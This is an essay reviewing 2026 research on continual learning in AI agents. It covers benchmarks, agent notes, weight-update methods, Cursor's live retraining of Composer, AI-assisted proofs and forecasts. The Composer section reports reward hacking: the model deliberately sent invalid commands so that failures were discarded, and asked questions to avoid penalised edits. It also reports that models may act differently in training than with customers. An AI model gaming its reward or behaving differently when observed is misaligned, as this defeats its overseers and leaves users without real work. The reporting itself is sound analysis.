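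Plasticity is how readily a learner takes in new information, and stability is how well it keeps using what it already knew. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) estimates both from the gains. Stability is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when the agent has only older knowledge to rely on. In the example it is −5, perhaps because the agent kept looking for tables that no longer existed. Plasticity is the gain on later tasks under the same conditions, which averages 20 in the example (10, 30 and 20).

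Forward transfer is the help that finished tasks give with tasks still to come. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, calculate both this and forgetting from a table like the one above. If $M_{j,k}$ is the score on batch $k$ after batch $j$, and there are $K$ batches, then

$$\text{forward} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} M_{j,k}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\max_{j\ge k} M_{j,k} - M_{K,k}\Big)$$

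The forward score is the average of the ten results on batches that the agent had not yet reached, which is 50.5. An agent that learned nothing would average 44 on the same ten, so learning from earlier batches added 6.5 points. Forgetting is the average drop from the agent's best score on each of the first four batches to its score on that batch at the end. The drops are 20, 15, 20 and 0, which average 13.75.

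### Agents with and without their memories

*Continual Learning Bench* covers six kinds of work, each with a hidden pattern that no model could have learned in training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a cryptically labeled database of Amazon reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names change. The other five involve radio signals, medical studies, poker, sales forecasts and a software project.

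Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory system, all with frozen weights. The simplest method, leaving the whole history in the context, did best. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 25.4 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent when it used a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent from plain context at $18 a run, but only 8.6 per cent from an elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, at $63 a run. Even the best combination gained clearly only on sales forecasts, radio signals and the database, and hardly at all on the other three.

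Asawa describes some of the failures. One agent lowered a sales forecast it thought was too high, decided the new one was too low, and returned to the original instead of trying something in between. Another ignored relevant notes about a medical study because it wrongly thought they came from a different study. Asawa also warns that the sequences may have been too short to expose the limits of keeping everything in the context.

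In July the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still had twelve systems and the same leader. *AGENTCL*, another 2026 benchmark, uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and reasoning. It criticises earlier tests for putting tasks in sequence with little analysis of how they relate.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models that autumn, on 120 professional jobs of five levels each. In one job, an engineer maintains an old version of a computer processor's design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect that version, then diagnoses a fault, adapts a fix, checks security and writes a warning for customers. To pass a level, it has to meet every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, and it can't try the next level until it passes. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best. It passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and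 47.7 per cent when it got a hint and a second attempt after failing. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 jobs.

These scores measure learning less directly than the benchmark's name suggests. The difference between the two runs measures the value of a hint and another try, and nobody ran the agents with their memories cleared, which *Continual Learning Exam* describes as a separate comparison. The agents also did better than the low number of finished jobs suggests. With second attempts, Opus 5 passed the first level of 86 per cent of jobs, then 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of the second to fifth levels that it reached. Its pass rate did not fall steadily even though the later levels have longer checklists, but the jobs that it got far into may have been the easier ones. Scores also depended heavily on the program around the model, with the same six models averaging 28.2 per cent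 in one program and 16.8 per cent in another.

An agent's memory can also lower its performance. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) ran ordinary benchmark tasks, not designed to teach anything, both separately and in sessions of up to 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in long sessions as when they started fresh, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average. All three wrote 20 to 60 per cent less text per task in the long sessions.

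The agents saved some effort by reusing their own earlier work, including its mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, left it on the disk, and reused it in later tasks. Scripts with such a fixed limit succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything.

The same experiment is some evidence against the expectation that longer contexts will solve the problem. When Froger and colleagues let agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history on the software tasks, instead of summarising it at about 200,000, all three models did worse. Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-start score, and DeepSeek 15.1 points below its own.

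### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

The newest models have made clearer progress on a card game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure game about exploring a wilderness, which is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. An agent plays the opening section ten times with its weights frozen, taking notes. The first eight games are practice, and the agent's score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of the last two.

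When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement, even over 30 games. Epoch AI then added a control that subtracts the result of agents that get only two games and must score as high as they can immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier gain by Opus 5.5, unless the version of the test explains it, but both results suggest that models are getting better at learning from practice.

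Epoch AI calculates learning slightly differently for humans and AI agents. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares each person's last two games with their first two. It says this may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew the early games wouldn't count. If so, the gap between the models and the 13 human players is smaller than it appears.

Here too, high scores didn't always reflect learning. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped partly because it found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also found it, and Epoch AI banned the card. An outside audit of the July version criticized agents for filling their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and not correcting contradictions. Epoch AI declined to require cleaner notes because it regards good note-keeping as part of the ability it is testing. It has seen more capable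 models write better notes and gain more from them. These results are decent evidence that companies can improve how models learn on the job without changing their weights during use, at least over ten games with a clear score.

### What notes can teach a frozen model

Tablan and two colleagues measured how much an agent can learn from notes about its own mistakes. The agent worked for an imaginary bank and talked to customers played by another model. It could search about 700 policy documents. It succeeded at a task if it left the bank's records in the correct state. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and after each conversation it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" for later use. In one version the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct actions after a failure.

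Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4 per cent of conversations without notes, 10.3 per cent when it learned from success or failure alone, and 17.0 per cent with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections. But Mistral retained what it learned more reliably without corrections. After solving a task once, it solved it again on the next attempt 88 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent with corrections. Sonnet did so 83 per cent of the time with corrections.

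Tablan argues that the agent did more than save the answers, because the simulated customers behave differently each time and each model also did better when it read the other's notes. Mistral reached 28.9 per cent with notes written by Sonnet, far more than with its own, so the notes contain information that is useful beyond the model that wrote them. But they hardly helped with new tasks. By the end of the first round, the agent had notes from nearly a hundred tasks, yet Sonnet solved 26 tasks in that round with notes and 22 without. Tablan thinks this is because the banking tasks have little in common. The agent learned to handle recurring situations, which is useful in a bank, but the experiment gives little evidence that it was getting better at banking tasks in general. The company that makes the note-taking system ran the study, and it ran each condition only once.

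Agents that choose what to write down may learn nothing useful. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) describes an experiment called Continual-ARC, in which small grid puzzles return later with new inputs. The researchers tested three agent programs built on GPT-6 Luna. When the agents chose what to keep, they saved practically no effort. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded its notes almost every time a puzzle returned, but the notes held only general advice. Another, prime-agent, never created its store of lasting notes. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, they saved between 17 and 62 per cent of the effort that learning could have saved.

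An instruction that helps with one kind of task can also worsen performance on others. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair programs over twelve rounds and save short instructions that had passed tests. Without any new instructions, the agent averaged 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average fell to 0.713 when it applied a new instruction to every kind of bug, but rose to 0.816 when it used the same instruction only for the kind of bug that had produced it. The researchers labelled the kinds of bug in advance, whereas an agent in practical use would have to recognise them itself.

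Agents can forget even when their weights don't change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist helpers to agents in stages, and the agents then fail some tasks they could do before. In the worst case, the measure of retained ability dropped by 34.7 per cent. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem with programs that repeatedly improve an agent's setup. The improvements built on one another only when the process also guarded against breaking what already worked.

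### What changing the weights can teach

Fallah and colleagues took the other approach with Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. They gave it several complicated rules, and a second model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. While Qwen3-8B worked through 100 scenarios in five groups, a training program kept updating a small adapter, using recent conversations and an automatic check of whether the model had followed the rules. For comparison, the researchers also gave the frozen model examples from earlier scenarios in its context. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model followed the rules, averaged over nine trials, and forgetting in percentage points.

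| Method | Unseen scenarios (forward) | Forgetting | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not measured | not measured | 27.2 |
| Examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Weight changes, PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Weight changes, REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Weight changes, self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

PPO and REINFORCE++ are standard reinforcement learning methods that learn from a score, while self-distillation can also learn from written feedback. All three worked better than putting examples in the model's context, which left the model slightly worse than no learning. Reusing each conversation for several rounds of training helped, but reusing it for too long made training unstable.

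The result is impressive for 100 scenarios and two processors, but an 8-billion-weight model may be unusually bad at using examples, and the researchers did not try notes like those Tablan's agents wrote. They also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same type, so the table would not show whether training had damaged other abilities, such as the model's French.

Other researchers try to design methods that prevent that damage. Sparse memory finetuning gives a model many small memory slots and changes only the few most relevant to a new fact. Google's Nested Learning divides a network into parts that update at different speeds. Asawa and colleagues observe that researchers tend to judge methods that change a model's weights by whether the model learns the facts it is given or improves on a prepared task. Those tests don't show whether an agent would get better as it worked.

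### Comparing the two routes

Mistral with corrections and Qwen with self-distillation both finished with about 2.7 times their initial success rate, but the similarity is a coincidence. Mistral's corrections contained the solutions to tasks it was about to repeat, whereas Qwen more than doubled its success rate on scenarios it had not yet seen. On this evidence, changing the weights produced more forward transfer, but Qwen's scenarios also had far more in common with one another than Mistral's banking tasks did, so there was more to transfer.

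A fair comparison would give one model the same tasks and feedback in two runs, store the lessons as notes in one and as weight changes in the other, and test unrelated skills afterwards. *Continual Learning Bench* accepts both kinds of system, but its first release included no systems that changed weights. Until someone runs this comparison on a leading model, the measurements don't show that either method is better in general. But notes already work with the strongest models, people can read them, and other models can use them.

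Froger and colleagues trained Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, to make better use of its own history. The model continued a recorded session of about 100,000 tokens through six more tasks, and its reward for each task depended partly on how well it did on later ones. Patel had suggested much the same idea to Karpathy in 2025.

Training on personal-assistant tasks carried over to software tasks that the model had never practised. A copy that had trained on separate tasks did 21.9 points worse in long software sessions than when it started fresh, while a copy that had trained inside sessions did only 6.0 points worse. This second copy also went back to testing its work more often. These results support Amodei's view that poor use of long contexts comes partly from training. But the second copy still did better when it started fresh, so training inside sessions had reduced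 the harm from earlier experience on the software tasks without making that experience helpful.

### Months of work and answers nobody can check

A few dozen tasks can show that an agent learns, but not how long it would keep learning. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays but contains only 934 questions. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gave five models twelve hours to learn in realistic environments, and their average scores over 134 tasks closely followed a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. By that curve, Claude Opus 4.8 reaches about 30 points after one hour, 48 after six and 51 after twelve, and would never pass 55. But twelve hours of data can't rule out that after three weeks an agent would find a better approach and start improving again, or that its notes would by then be full of outdated advice.

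Small losses also matter more over a longer period. If Mistral kept solving 88 per cent of the tasks it had solved the time before, then after ten more rounds it would have solved only 28 per cent of the tasks it started with every time. Human employees usually make fewer mistakes with practice, but four rounds are too few to tell whether an agent would too.

Most of these experiments also gave the agent reliable feedback. The bank's records were either correct or not, and Fallah and colleagues' program could check whether a rule had held. Tablan acknowledges that feedback in real workplaces can be late, missing or wrong. A company's strategy adviser may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then the outcome may owe more to luck. An agent that learned from an unreliable judge might only get better at getting the judge's approval, as Karpathy's model did with "dhdhdhdh".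 Asawa hopes to add tasks without clear right answers, such as learning what a particular user wants, but doubts that today's models can imitate users well enough for a test.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies work closer to the kind that would matter for the autonomous-learning transition. Its agents do a series of machine-learning research projects, and it measures whether earlier projects help them start better, run better experiments and get better results. The agents form their own hypotheses, but they work on assigned tasks with a fixed budget, and they can run their code to see how well it works.

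*Continual Learning Exam* ranks learners in five tiers, and the highest is close to what Byrnes means by open-ended autonomous learning. An agent in that tier would choose its own research problems, decide how to check its findings and keep building on them. The paper puts the workflows of current products such as Codex in the lowest tier, where fixed rules determine how an agent learns. It describes early signs of the second tier, where the agent decides how it learns but people still set its goals. Experts wrote the assignments and checklists for all 600 levels, so an agent could pass them all without showing that it could choose its own problems or decide how to check its findings.

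## What systems in use have learned, and what they achieve without learning

Researchers have mostly tested weight changes on small models, but one company, Cursor, has tried them on a product in daily use. Cursor makes a program for writing software with AI agents. Its own model, Composer, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its customers' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

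### How Cursor's loop works

When a programmer asks for a change, Cursor's Composer model edits the code. The programmer usually reacts within about an hour, for example by keeping the edit or writing back to complain. Cursor's software records the reaction and turns it into a reward. Once Cursor has collected billions of tokens from such sessions, a training program adjusts all of Composer's weights to make the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor then tests whether the new version is noticeably worse at anything. If it isn't, Cursor releases it to customers and starts collecting again.

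Cursor had already used this method on Tab, a simpler model that suggests code as a programmer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from whether people accepted its suggestions.

Developers normally train coding agents in simulated projects. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who instructs the agent is much harder, and training with real customers removes that problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano gives another reason to train with real customers, which is that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and it behaves differently in training than with customers.

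The five-hour cycle also keeps the training data recent. Reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the behaviour, because a score for an older version's behaviour may be a poor guide to what the current version should do. Jackson and colleagues say that training on old data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped helping.

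Cursor measured the gains by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live customers. With the retrained model, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest but worthwhile for a company with many customers. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds of training produced them, so it is hard to tell whether the improvements would keep adding up for months or soon level off.

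### What Composer learned that Cursor didn't want

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer tried to use a tool with an invalid command. Composer then began to send invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

A small calculation shows why this paid. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds with probability $p$. An honest attempt then scores on average

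$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

Discarding a training example has the same effect as scoring it 0, so a broken command scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In the example they now score −1, and no honest attempt can average less than that.

The other trick was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. A good programmer also asks when instructions are unclear, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Staff noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

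Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger danger with real customers but harder to get away with, because customers who want their work done will object. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, then raising it must produce a better model. The difficulty is meeting that condition, which the reward failed to do in both cases. Cursor's loop is a working version of what Silver and Sutton proposed, in which rewards are based on consequences and people correct the rewards when they go wrong. So far, engineers have made those corrections after noticing something odd. The corrections worked on a model that was avoiding penalties, which is very different from the scheming agent that Byrnes worries about.

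The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns, as others have, that safety tests go out of date once a model's weights change. Cursor avoids most of this problem by testing each version before release. But data collection and training presumably take up much of the five hours, leaving little time for thorough safety tests. Cassano's remark also suggests that Composer might behave differently in tests than in real use.

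Composer also learns differently from an employee. Customer feedback is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make any progress. If Composer found the online shop's payment bug, that session would be a tiny part of billions of tokens and would barely change its weights. Composer learns what programmers in general like. Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to what Patel wants.

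Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since bought Cursor. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it said it had trained alongside Cursor. The models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok but not Composer. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running.

### Three speeds of learning

As of early December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had announced a leading model whose weights change as customers use it. Weaker candidates include models from Writer, which periodically incorporate recent insights into their weights, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in the company. Another is Grok 4.20. Early in the year, Musk promised weekly upgrades to it, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post by BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories. Those upgrades could come from ordinary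 training, though, and the post gives no evidence that Grok was learning from its users' sessions.

The leading systems still learn in use, at speeds that depend on where the lesson is stored. The fastest learning happens within a session. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and one Claude divided the work among several copies. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains the transcript of a copy that worked alone for three and a half hours. The copy established that the approach it had been told to try did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. By any ordinary standard, the copy learned from failure, but another copy would start without the lesson unless it had been saved.

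Saved notes carry lessons from one session to the next. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when it starts, where a team might record how to run its tests or which folder to leave alone. Cursor has a similar system of rules. Coding agents can also use skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes small programs for a particular kind of task. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the rest when needed. An agent can also leave lessons in the work itself, for instance by rewriting code it had misread so that the next agent won't misread it.

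Notes can support a very large project if they are reliable. Anthropic reports that in August Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to translate a known argument into Lean and fill every gap. It wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's notes on the proof, each theorem had a "card" in a shared network, and its proof was added to the card once the system had accepted it, so later work could build on it.

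These cards let thousands of results accumulate without changing the model's weights. Saved work can preserve mistakes, as when one of Froger and colleagues' agents kept reusing a faulty script. The cards avoided this common problem because a theorem that has passed Lean is true, even if it turns out to be useless, so it can't pass on a false step.

The slowest learning happens between releases, when developers train a new model, but the gains can be large. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cognition applied more reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7, a model that had already been through a lot of it. The resulting model, SWE-1.7, scored 42.3 per cent on one coding benchmark, against 30.1 per cent for Kimi's coding model. Evidently, more reinforcement learning could still improve the model.

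However, these improvements rarely include lessons from a customer's own use. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, companies usually correct the system, patch its instructions and close the ticket, but the same kind of mistake comes back later, and the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

Cursor's method speeds up the slowest of these processes until it looks like learning on the job. Each version of Composer has fixed weights and learns nothing while in use, but Cursor replaces it after a few hours. The service as a whole does learn, which meets the definition of continual learning used here, provided the tests catch any loss of older skills. By the same reasoning, any company that trains its next model on customers' sessions is running a very slow continual learner, so whether a system "learns continually" depends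 partly on how long people are willing to wait for an update.

### The unit distance conjecture

AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics while companies were still working on these methods. This suggests that models can go beyond what people already knew without continual learning.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Put $n$ points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. By rescaling the grid, Erdős did a little better, with

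$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. As $n$ grows, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ could be 0.014. That is tiny, but it never shrinks, so the conjecture is false.

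Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose additional symmetries allow more pairs of points at the right distance. It showed that suitable systems exist by using theory that algebraic number theorists knew well but nobody had expected to matter for this problem.

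OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search for proofs. The model produced a proof of this problem when OpenAI was trying it on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but said little about how it trained the model.

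Mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". A column for the Mathematical Association of America pointed out that the model used known methods, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep applying those methods until one worked. The column added that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

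Either way, the result weakens the argument that a system trained on human writing can't go beyond human knowledge. Nobody knew the result before, and the model seems to have found it by connecting two subjects that few people know equally well. One success is less clear evidence of models' general ability. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that Erdős posed thousands of questions. A model that tries many of them may solve the ones that happen to suit it.

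### The Riemann hypothesis

That objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Some of the zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every other zero $s$ lies on a single line in the complex plane:

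$$\zeta(s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean proof but no ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have written in total.

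Independent mathematicians checked the proof within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files, rerunning them through Lean's core checker, and then running a second checker written independently by other programmers. None of these steps found an error. Rubinstein also explained why the five main theorems, as written in Lean, match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

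Most of what is public about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof comes from Alpöge's letter, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He thought the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument, which was one of Claude's contributions, would astonish fellow mathematicians.

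So a person chose the direction and carried the project through six weeks, and OpenAI had published a useful piece of mathematics at the start. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the same hypothesis with much less guidance, and Claude failed, although it discovered something new about the zeros. The model may also have improved between August and November, so the human shouldn't get all the credit for the difference. But Alpöge could remember in November what he had learned in October, while Claude needed its context and saved files to do so.

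### Whether continual learning is still the missing ability

The mathematical results are good evidence for Amodei's view that AI could make plenty of discoveries without continual learning, because nobody had to solve continual learning first. According to Williams, the six months between the two announcements also included a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October.

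Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that the models, like AlphaProof, had already learned from experience through reinforcement learning before release. The results would then support their claim that such learning takes AI beyond human data, but count against the idea that it must continue during use. The strength of that support is unclear, because the laboratories have not published enough to show how much of the models' skill came from practice and how much from text. OpenAI says its model was not specifically trained for mathematics, but its general training may still have included a great deal of it. Sutton's stronger claim, that text is a bad place to start, looks less plausible than it did in 2025.

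Byrnes's argument is harder to judge because it is about inventing concepts and then building on them. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If this proof contains new mathematics, a model with fixed weights helped invent it, and Byrnes would have to explain how. If it mainly connects existing areas, he can say that the model used concepts already in its weights. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on the Lean version for thirteen necessary steps that it doesn't prove.

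A more direct test would leave out the mathematician. Developers could give a fixed model several months and its own notes, but no new publications, and see whether its later discoveries depended on its earlier ones. The Fermat project met some of these conditions, but Claude was following a proof that people already understood.

None of these results shows whether a model can learn the job of Patel's editors. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Mathematics suits a system that forgets, because a problem's full statement fits in the context, and so does much of the background. A wedding planner needs to know which relatives aren't speaking to each other, and may find that out only through experience.

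The Riemann proof was also useful before anyone had read it, because Lean could check all 17 million lines. A legal argument of that length would be useless, because no program could check it in the same way. Even in programming, where feedback is better than in most jobs, Composer found two ways to exploit its reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, draws a more worrying conclusion from the fact that proofs can be checked. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams doubts that anyone knows how far the skill extends, and one theorem isn't enough to tell. But much AI research can be tested quickly. For example, a researcher can train a small network with a new learning algorithm and see within hours whether it forgets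 less. If Yudkowsky is right, models that don't learn in use could help develop successors that do.

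## Surveys and dated forecasts

Several forecasters have given dates for continual learning, or for events that would require it. The dates range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, partly because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different things. Two groups have tried to rate how far AI systems were from continual learning, and one of the forecasts depends on their rating.

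### Ratings of the gap

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a well-educated adult. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of such a person's mind. They tested ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and hearing, drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence and each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's only zero.

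Four of the storage points are for forming associations, such as remembering a new acquaintance's name or applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. Three are for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three are for exact recall of something like a grocery list. A product could retrieve the list from a saved file, although Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long contexts as "capability contortions" that hide the weakness in storage. Most of the points are for memory rather than skill, so a system could earn them and still be no better at choosing Patel's clips after six months.

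The total also depends on how much a zero should matter. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get 9 points for being fast and none for memory, and doubts that anything unable to retain new information deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that don't let a strength make up for a weakness. One of these is the geometric mean. If $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ are the ten scores, each out of 100, the ordinary average $A$ and the geometric mean $G$ are

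$$A = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10}}{10}, \qquad G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}$$

GPT-5's ordinary average is 57, but its geometric mean is zero because its storage score is zero and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. If the storage score rose to 50 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise only to 62, while the geometric mean would rise to 57. So continual learning is either less than a quarter of what GPT-5 is missing (10 of 43 points) or nearly all of it, depending on whether other abilities can compensate for its absence. They evidently can in mathematics, since models with fixed weights have solved famous problems.

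*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except storage, which needs a breakthrough. It compares the size of that breakthrough to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, not to a "paradigm shift" like the arrival of pretrained transformers. It also calls the timing of this advance the most uncertain. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Storage is worth 10 points, and a model with full marks for everything else would still need more than half of them, so his forecast implies at least an even chance of substantial long-term memory by the end of 2028.

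The other rating comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues) describes the state of AI in September 2025 and proposes eight indicators of progress towards systems that could automate most cognitive work. One is continual learning after release. UK AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), reports that some of the experts interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without it. The summary suggests watching for models that adapt their own weights in real applications, not just in laboratory demonstrations. Cursor's loop only partly fits this description, because Cursor ran the training, not Composer. UK AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough, so the list of indicators gives little weight to views like Sutton's.

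Most of those experts also agreed that AI systems failed to produce original scientific insights. Seven months after the summary appeared, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. AI systems' ability to learn on the job has changed much less since then. Limitations on such a list can be overcome years apart, so fast progress on one is weak evidence about when another will be overcome. Neither group appears to have published new ratings, and both groups' existing ratings predate the improvement with practice that Epoch AI measured in 2026.

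### The dates

Patel's date, from June 2025, is the best known. He put even odds on AI being able to learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work by 2032. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as deeply as a person would. He gave an earlier date, 2028, for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, so he evidently thought learning a job was harder than a week of complicated computer work. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when computing power can no longer grow so fast. The 2032 date is therefore the midpoint of a very wide range, and he thought a fairly normal world in the 2040s was quite possible.

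Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied under the essay that this was their only serious disagreement. He saw an even chance by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Two months earlier, his group had published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which the leading company trains its best model on new data every week and eventually every day, including more and more data from real work. In the scenario, this happens clumsily in early 2027 and more elegantly by the middle of the year. Its writers thought this course of events was the most likely one, though their median dates were later.

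Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast. In December 2025 he said that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, a prediction that Transformer contrasts with Patel's view. In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that agents good enough to work like employees were about a decade away. He listed the lack of continual learning among several faults in current agents, such as clumsiness with computers, so continual learning could be solved years earlier without contradicting his estimate.

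| Forecaster | Date made | Event predicted | Date or probability | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | The leading company updates its model's weights daily, partly on data from real work | Early 2027 | Writers later graded overall progress as slower than the scenario |
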